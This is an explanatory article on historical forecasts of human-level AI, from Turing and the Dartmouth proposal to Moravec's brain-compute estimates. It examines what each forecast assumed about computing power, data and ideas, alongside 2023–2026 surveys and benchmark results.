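# Past predictions of human-level AI and what they assumed about data and computing power

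## What a forecast of human-level AI assumes about data and computing power

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the 1950s. Muehlhauser (2016), who reread the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that some researchers in the 1950s thought it would take a couple of decades. Each prediction depends on a view, often unstated, of what is in short supply. Forecasters who expect faster computers to bring about human-level AI treat computing power as scarce. Others have thought that what was scarce was knowledge and examples to learn from, or ideas.

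### What counts as human level

The date in a forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster words the target. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2047. For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation, the pooled answers did not reach 50% until 2116.

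Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates are 69 years apart. The gap may be a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer, or respondents may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. A difference of opinion about computers or data seems unlikely to explain the gap, since both dates came from the same survey in the same month.

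Some definitions limit the resources a system may use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that could do all the work but cost more than that would not qualify, so the definition limits how much computing it may use. The median expert on the institute's panel expects most panelists to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) by 2047, both assuming that this happens before 2100.

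In 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, were much earlier: September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI. In an older wording of the weaker target, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* limited the data a system could use. It required the system to score at the 75th percentile in school mathematics after seeing fewer than ten of the exams, and to master a video game within 100 hours of play. Longterm Wiki reproduces the criteria for the stronger target, which include assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine.

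Under looser definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that AI became general once it mastered language, a case he made in print in 2023. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI already existed, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that the working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it across ten equally weighted abilities.

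### Compute, data and the efficiency of learning

Compute, short for computing power, can mean either a total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, or a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, which produced the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of chips that sustained 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to perform that many operations, and a cluster half the size would need nearly eight months. Developers have increased both the rate of computation and the length of training runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

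Training a model also differs from running it. Training compute is the total computing used to produce a model, while inference, the computing needed to run it, recurs with every answer. Both use the same stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. A model could be cheap enough to run but too expensive for anyone to train, so a forecaster has to say whether a calculation covers training, inference or both.

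Training data are the examples from which a system learns. AI developers use text, demonstrations, and tasks with answers that a program can grade. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and receives a reward for good ones. Developers measure text in tokens. OpenAI equates one token with about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens.

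A learner with higher sample efficiency needs fewer examples to reach a given skill. Someone who can drive after twenty lessons, for example, has higher sample efficiency than someone who needs sixty. Language models have much lower sample efficiency than people. A child of 13 may have met about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), whereas Meta's Llama-3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. With the child's words converted to tokens, Llama-3 learned from roughly 110,000 times as much data, which is more than the "three to four orders of magnitude" that the same paper gives for language models in general. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimated 200 million tokens for a person by adulthood and tens to hundreds of trillions for leading models. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion.

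These ratios are rough measures of sample efficiency. They leave out everything a child learns by sight and touch, and the model and the child end up with different skills. No 13-year-old, for example, can answer questions on tax law in a dozen languages. Still, a correction for these differences would have to be enormous to close the gap. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher Musser interviewed, sees the gap as a reason not to call such models "general", because he thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from less reading than a person does.

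### Requirement, supply and sufficiency

A forecast of human-level AI based on data or computing power has three parts. The requirement is how much of the resource human-level AI needs. The supply is how much of it people will have each year. Sufficiency is the assumption that human-level AI will follow once the supply meets the requirement.

Suppose that a forecaster in an invented case thinks human-level AI needs a thousand times more of some resource than anyone has today, and that the supply grows tenfold every five years. A thousand is ten multiplied by itself three times, so the supply catches up after three periods of five years, or fifteen years. In general, if R is the requirement, S the present supply and n the number of years in which the supply grows tenfold, then

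waiting time = n × log₁₀(R / S).

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, even a large error in that requirement changes it fairly little. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the wait grows from fifteen years to twenty. An error in the growth rate matters more. If the supply takes ten years to grow tenfold instead of five, the wait doubles to thirty years. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has lately grown only 2.5-fold a year. If training runs could grow no faster than that, the same increase would take about seven and a half years.

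The same arithmetic can't correct an error in the sufficiency premise. If that premise is false, the full resource will be available after the fifteen years, but human-level AI will not exist. The formula can't give a revised date because it doesn't include whatever else is needed. Critics of AI forecasts often dispute this premise, and they can reject the date even if they accept every figure for requirement and supply. In a 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that he had heard for a quarter of a century that the field would solve its problems "next year with a little bit more data".

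A forecaster may also treat compute as only partly sufficient, expecting that human-level AI will still require some years of further research or suitable data that may not become available. The date when there is enough compute is then the earliest that human-level AI could arrive, and the actual date depends on something the forecaster has not measured.

### When an input is the binding constraint

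An input is necessary if the result cannot happen without it. It is the binding constraint if increasing it alone would bring the result sooner.

An input can be necessary without being the binding constraint, the one that limits output. Suppose a bakery has flour for 300 loaves a day and one oven that can bake 100. It needs flour to make bread, but more flour would not produce any extra loaves, while a second oven would produce 100 more. Oven capacity is the binding constraint until the bakery has three ovens. Flour then becomes the constraint, and a fourth oven would stand idle. Similarly, evidence that AI needs vast amounts of data does not show that data limits the pace of progress. The binding constraint can also change as developers relieve each shortage, so a claim about it should specify a date.

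The bakery is a simple case because flour cannot replace an oven. Output is the smaller of what the flour allows and what the oven allows, so only raising the smaller limit increases it. On a farm, fertiliser can make up for some missing land. More of either raises the harvest, so both meet the definition of a binding constraint at once. The important questions are then how much each would add to the harvest and at what cost.

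Compute and data can partly substitute for each other, and researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the trade-off between them. Developers can also use compute to produce data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces its own attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the graded attempts serve as training material. A model can also write synthetic data, which is text or solutions from which another model learns. Tom Davidson gives a recent example in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He writes that the limited stock of good text on the internet was a reason to expect slower progress in 2025, but new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. However, he notes that purely synthetic data often work less well than a mixture that includes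 some human writing.

Better methods can reduce the need for both compute and data. When they reach the same performance with less compute, researchers call it algorithmic progress. Better data can also save compute. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that better data produced a large share of the measured efficiency gains, which researchers usually credit to algorithms.

It is hard to tell from what companies buy whether data or computing power is limiting their progress. A laboratory that is short of data may buy chips to generate more, and an observer who looked only at its spending would conclude that it lacked computing power.

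### Three kinds of data shortage

"Not enough data" can describe quite different situations. Davidson, who credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley, separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

When data are short in quantity, developers need more examples of a kind they already have, such as encyclopedia articles or programming exercises of the same difficulty. When quality is lacking, the data show the right skills at too low a standard. Adding harder exercises or step-by-step solutions by experts would help, as would removing the poor examples. Coverage is incomplete when a skill is missing from the data altogether. Davidson gives the example of financial modelling, where a developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

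Tokens measure the quantity of data well, so a forecaster can compare the number of tokens required with the number available and calculate a date. They measure quality less well, because a token from an expert's worked solution may teach a model more than a thousand from idle chatter. They are almost useless for measuring coverage. Ten times more text about everything except factory work teaches a model little about running a factory, so data with gaps in coverage may be insufficient even when the supply looks ample. A model can add to the supply by generating more examples of what it already does well, but it has much less to go on for a skill it has never seen, unless it can practise the task and find out whether it succeeded.

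### AI in December 2026 and the claim about data

As of December 2026, AI systems outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work and remain unreliable at others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and 62.7% in the standard set-up. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified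 it. Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it, and AGI Society points out that no generally accepted test exists. Compute has also kept growing, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Some researchers now hold that further progress is limited by data rather than compute. They claim that more of the right data would bring human-level AI sooner even if compute stayed the same, and that adding compute alone would help little.

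## What the founders of the field predicted, 1950 to 1973

Most of the field's founders thought that the computers of the 1950s and 1960s, or somewhat larger ones, would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and that the hard part was working out how to program them. Hardly any of them estimated how many examples a machine would need to learn from.

### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing devised the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50% by guessing. Meeting this target would be much easier than building human-level AI. Turing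 also hoped that machines would one day rival people in every purely intellectual field, but he gave no date.

Turing stated the requirement as an amount of storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or bits. He favoured the lower figures, and he thought that most of the capacity held visual memories and that higher thinking used only a very small fraction. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind player. That is 125 megabytes, or half the figure he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The computer at Manchester stored only about 165,000 bits, but he believed that engineers could already build a store of 10^7. From there, capacity had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years, or tenfold every twenty-five.

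Turing doubted that computers needed to be any faster, because their components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage over the brain. A computer that takes one step at a time, at a thousand times the speed of a nerve cell, can keep up with only about a thousand cells, and the brain has tens of billions working at once. The speed Turing cited is enough only if nearly all of those cells are irrelevant to the imitation game.

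With storage within reach and speed sufficient, he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

The result matches his storage requirement, so he was imagining that people would fill the whole store by hand. The calculation makes no allowance for weekends or, as he admitted, for discarded work. At 250 working days a year, the same 10^9 digits would require eighty people. The scarce input in this calculation is the program's content, which in 1950 meant programmers' labour.

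Turing wanted a quicker method and proposed a machine that learns. Programmers would write a program to imitate a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain, like a new notebook, had little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the initial program would be short. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Finding a good child program would take trial and error, which he compared to evolution. He expected an experimenter to work faster than natural selection, though, because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause.

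Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment alone. He wrote that a pupil with no other contact with the teacher can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. If each signal carries one bit, a machine that had to learn a billion bits this way would need a billion signals, or one every second for 32 years. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language as well. He had taught one simple child machine a few things himself, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

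By 2000 an ordinary home computer could store far more than the 125 megabytes Turing had assumed, but no program could play the imitation game to his standard. His assumption about education was less accurate than his assumption about storage, because the machines that eventually learned to converse needed many thousands of times as much text as a child encounters. Turing had identified learning as the way around the programming problem, but he had no evidence about how much material it would take.

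### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, four researchers in the United States proposed the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to work on the subject for two months. The researchers assumed that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language and the formation of concepts, but gave no date for human-level AI.

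The 1955 "Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" said that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. It also said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity", but the inability to write programs that make full use of the machines. John McCarthy, the first of the proposal's four signatories, later argued that existing computers were sufficient.

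The proposal lists seven topics, including networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought. None concerns where a learning machine would get its examples or how many it would need. If people can describe intelligence precisely enough to program it, they have little reason to collect examples. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than the participants had thought, a remark Muehlhauser takes from a history of the field.

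### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and his colleague Allen Newell set dates for some of their predictions. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of a talk that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He then said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date.

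In the extracts quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell held that "any large high-speed computer" could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning, so they assumed that the hardware already existed. They thought the field had lacked a theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems for which they have no exact procedure, and they believed that they now had the elements of one. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs. His examples included one that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors, and one that found proofs in logic.

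The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late and by a different method, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The biographical article *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts Simon's own chess programs, which imitated people's selective search for a move, with stronger later ones such as Deep Thought, which used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. In chess, at least, computing power was scarcer than Simon had supposed, and a theory of human heuristics was unnecessary.

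In an email exchange about the talk, Simon called its four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This is hard to reconcile with the ten-year deadline, though it makes more sense if he cared mainly about the direction of progress.

Simon wrote in a 1960 essay that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. This is his most quoted line, and writers often date it to 1965. Read alone, it is a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant this, because the next sentences of the essay describe work that people would keep. Simon expected people to retain their greatest comparative advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving,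 and in face-to-face services.

Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Suppose machines are a hundred times as productive as people at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at mending roofs. While machines are scarce, it is more efficient to use them for bookkeeping and have people mend roofs, even though machines are better at both. Simon's passage is therefore consistent with his claim that machines would be able to do any work, which was wrong by 1980 as a statement about technology. He still expected people to have jobs, because machine time would cost something, so his economic forecast allowed for scarce computing power, unlike his technical forecast.

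In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that Simon's economic predictions about the workplace of 1985 had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike his better-known predictions about AI. Machines took over tasks with a well-defined structure, and people moved towards tasks that called for judgement, perception and movement.

### Good's estimates of date and cost

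Unlike most early forecasters, the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave ranges and estimated what the machine would cost. In 1959, according to Muehlhauser's collection of quotations, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which puts its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if the machine was possible within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. Good also predicted that once people had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow.

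In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had spent billions of years on a human baby's ancestors but only about a million of those years on human ones. He thought that matching the baby would then only take a larger machine, at many times the expense, and that a machine equal to the infant Newton would cost only slightly more. People would then educate the machine and teach it how it was built. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion.

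In Good's argument, someone first has to discover the design of the lizard, and the rest is then a matter of paying for more hardware. He assumed that ability would follow from making a sound basic design large enough, which is close to what many AI developers came to believe half a century later. He named education as a separate step but did not ask how much of it the machine would need.

In 1959 I. J. Good expected a "really useful artificial brain" in about 1979. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had slipped by fifteen years in eleven, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. Some of the slippage is explained by the later targets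 being more demanding.

### Minsky, and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s.

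Minsky worried little about hardware, and his remarks in a 1961 panel discussion show why. He pointed out that researchers were using the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, on problems ten times harder than it had handled two or three years earlier. The machine was the same, so the gain had come from better programs. He doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he did not rule it out. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky's observation was sound evidence that programs had limited progress up to 1961, but not that they would remain the limit all the way to human-level AI. He later estimated how many facts a mind needs, and so treated knowledge as a requirement too.

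The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that within months it would reach the level of genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and that many of them said they needed fifteen years.

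Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still said in an interview published in 1997 that Darrach had made it up. His denial isn't decisive, because he had an interest in the matter, but the rest of the article gives independent reasons to doubt the quotation. The article was about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described it hurrying from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, but one historian of the field writes that it could barely navigate a straight corridor. The article misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

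The quotation is therefore weak evidence of what Minsky believed, and because Darrach reported no reasoning behind the date, it is no evidence of what Minsky assumed about computers or data. Minsky recalled having shared McCarthy's estimate that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981. McCarthy gave a newspaper a similar range in 1977 and said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He said the Einsteins had to come first, so by then he plainly regarded ideas as scarcer than money or machines.

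### Why chess and theorem proving were misleading

The founders had seen small computers do things that people find hard. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), the best-known early critique of the field, lists the main successes. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with practice and beat a former Connecticut champion. By 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a computer playing legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board.

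Many researchers believed they could learn about intelligence in general from such results. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that young researchers of the time thought anyone who understood great chess would have understood the core of human thought. In *Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon also generalized from particular programs to the mind, and concluded that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver.

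Small machines looked adequate for chess and logic for two reasons. A few pages of rules define everything that matters in them, so a program needs almost no knowledge of the world and few or no examples. They also come in easy versions, which a machine can handle comfortably and still be millions of times too slow for the full ones. In checkers, the rules force captures and the pieces block one another, so Samuel's program could follow some lines of play as far as twenty moves ahead. A chess player has around thirty legal moves in a typical position, so looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means considering about 900 sequences. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 810,000, and six means more than 700 million.

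Newell, Shaw and Simon knew about this growth, but they estimated that a human chess player considers fewer than a hundred positions before choosing a move, and inferred that good heuristics would let a computer do the same. If they had been right, a computer of the 1950s would have been fast enough. The inference failed because nobody knew how people select those hundred positions, and the skill proved very hard to write down as rules. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves.

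### Dreyfus's objection

Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the research of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus reported that dramatic early successes in the field were repeatedly followed by unexpected difficulty. In machine translation, researchers soon built an automatic dictionary, but five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. In geometry, the designer of a program that proved school theorems wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting results about numbers within three years.

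Simon and his colleagues regarded such setbacks as delays. Dreyfus thought the setbacks showed that the remaining tasks differed in kind from those computers had mastered. He wrote that, by the optimists' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

Dreyfus argued that nobody could list in advance every fact a program might need. Someone betting on a horse race can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Dreyfus thought people avoid this dilemma because they are dimly aware of a great deal at the edge of their attention,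 and the relevant fact stands out without a search. He saw the same ability in a chess player who notices an undefended rook and in a reader who uses context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word.

He therefore rejected the founders' shared assumption that better heuristics and larger machines would be enough to produce general intelligence. He argued that programmers could never state the necessary knowledge as a list of separate facts and rules. He expected progress to continue in simple formal problems, such as checkers and elementary logic, but saw little hope for computers in chess and none in everyday activities such as using a natural language.

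Dreyfus's report was largely right about the programs of 1965. Muehlhauser had expected to find it misinformed, but concluded that its criticisms were mostly correct and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers answered the report in detail. Seymour Papert of MIT did, in a draft called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which included a chapter on whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties.

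Dreyfus's forecast about computers failed. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He conceded that for chess the objection was only practical, and thirty-two years later a fast enough machine overcame it. *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides by Wollowski (2024), revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation. By then, systems built on neural networks had overtaken people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. GPT-6 Astra's results on research-level problems have since removed that exception in much of mathematics.

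These systems run on digital computers, but they acquired their knowledge from examples rather than hand-written rules. Dreyfus had noticed that people learn informal skills this way, from good examples, but he did not foresee that a digital computer might do the same if it had enough examples and enough power to process them. As Muehlhauser observes, Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one running hand-written rules. This is only a partial defence, because Dreyfus also wrote that further progress on such tasks had to await computers "of an entirely different sort".

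Dreyfus considered one way in which an ordinary computer might succeed. If the brain obeys physical laws, a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations, and because solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. This part of his objection depended on the computing power available in 1965, which was about to grow enormously.

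### What the rest of the field believed

The texts of Turing, Simon, Good and Minsky are good evidence of what each man assumed at the time, but not of what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI gave no opinion about the pace of progress, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to give one.

Some sceptics left a record. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He thought both hardware and ideas were lacking. The simulated networks of the time had at most a few thousand nerve cells, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He added that even with ten billion components, nobody would know how to connect them. John Pierce of Bell Labs heard Minsky describe his hopes for the IBM 704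 and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and he allowed that the wait might be far longer. The Chess Programming Wiki page *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed on hearing Simon's prediction.

That recollection also shows why the original documents are better evidence than memories. The speaker places Simon's talk in 1956 and calls it a presidential address, but according to the published version, it was given at a banquet in November 1957.

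Even an authentic text may have been written for some purpose other than giving its author's best estimate. According to Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take intelligent machines seriously. Turing wrote that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and he defended conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research. A date offered for such reasons may be more hopeful than the one its author thought most likely. A 1972 survey seems to have been the first to ask a wider group of researchers for their own dates.

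## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

Most of the founders of AI thought their computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. In the 1970s a few researchers began to argue that the machines were about a million times too slow, and they developed a new way to forecast when computers would be fast enough. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to the year when a machine that powerful would be affordable.

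### Moravec's calculation of 1976

Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford, was programming a vehicle to avoid obstacles using a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) explained that his program took several minutes to process each picture. He often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped, and he could not try ideas that would make the program another ten or a hundred times slower. In a more technical essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to measure how far the computer fell short.

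He began with vision. The early stages of the visual system apply simple operations to an image, such as picking out edges or movement. Moravec treated each image as a million pixels, because the optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he took the eye to process ten images a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that carries out one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand of them on every image:

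1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even with tightly hand-written code. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds, while the visual system performs 1.6 million operations in that time. Moravec reduced this ratio to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, but the size of the reduction was a guess. The factor of a thousand was also uncertain, since he assumed that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the few layers near the retina that biologists had studied in detail.

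Moravec used a different method for the whole brain. He assumed that it has 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch on or off a thousand times per second, for a total of 4 × 10^13 bits per second. He estimated the PDP-10's power at 8.5 to 27 million bits per second, depending on how many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. By these estimates, the brain was 1.5 to 5 million times more powerful, a gap he described as a factor of about a million.

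He thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. On his forecast, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986. At the old rate of decline, it would not have bought that many until 1991.

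Moravec argued that ability would follow from computing power, and compared AI with flight. Designers of early aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak, and he wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He doubted that intelligence was especially hard to design, because octopuses and birds had evolved it separately from mammals. He also claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. Faster computers, he argued, would also help people find better methods by letting them test rival schemes instead of searching for an efficient one by thought alone.

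### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power of the day. That was a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. McCarthy also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. He therefore thought progress was limited by ideas rather than computing power.

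McCarthy supported this with a test based on Moravec's own figures. A slow computer with enough memory can do whatever a fast one can, if its user is willing to wait. A thousand operations on a single million-pixel picture, at 160 seconds each, would take about 44 hours, or about nine hours on a newer model of the computer. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on one picture. McCarthy called the claim that such solutions existed for most AI problems "simply false".

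This was a strong argument that nobody in 1976 knew how to make a computer see, but a weaker one that speed did not matter, because researchers rarely find a working program at the first attempt. Someone who waits 44 hours for each result can run only about 200 experiments a year. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

Later work on neural networks supports part of each man's position. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, uses about 1.4 billion operations to name the main object in a small photograph. At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 could have done this in about 23 minutes, provided that it could fetch the network's 60 million adjustable numbers from disk. Naming objects is only part of human vision, but McCarthy was right that a well-programmed computer of 1976 could do that part. But no programmer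 could have written those 60 million numbers. The network learned them from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 15,000 years. Finding the good program took far more computing power than running it. It also took a large collection of examples, which had played no part in the dispute.

McCarthy joked that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins. In a later version from 1978, which Guillén Torres quotes in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy added two Maxwells and five Faradays.

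### How Moravec's date moved from the 1980s to 2030

Moravec revised his forecast several times over the next two decades, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes what he expected at each stage.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine and budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
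| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
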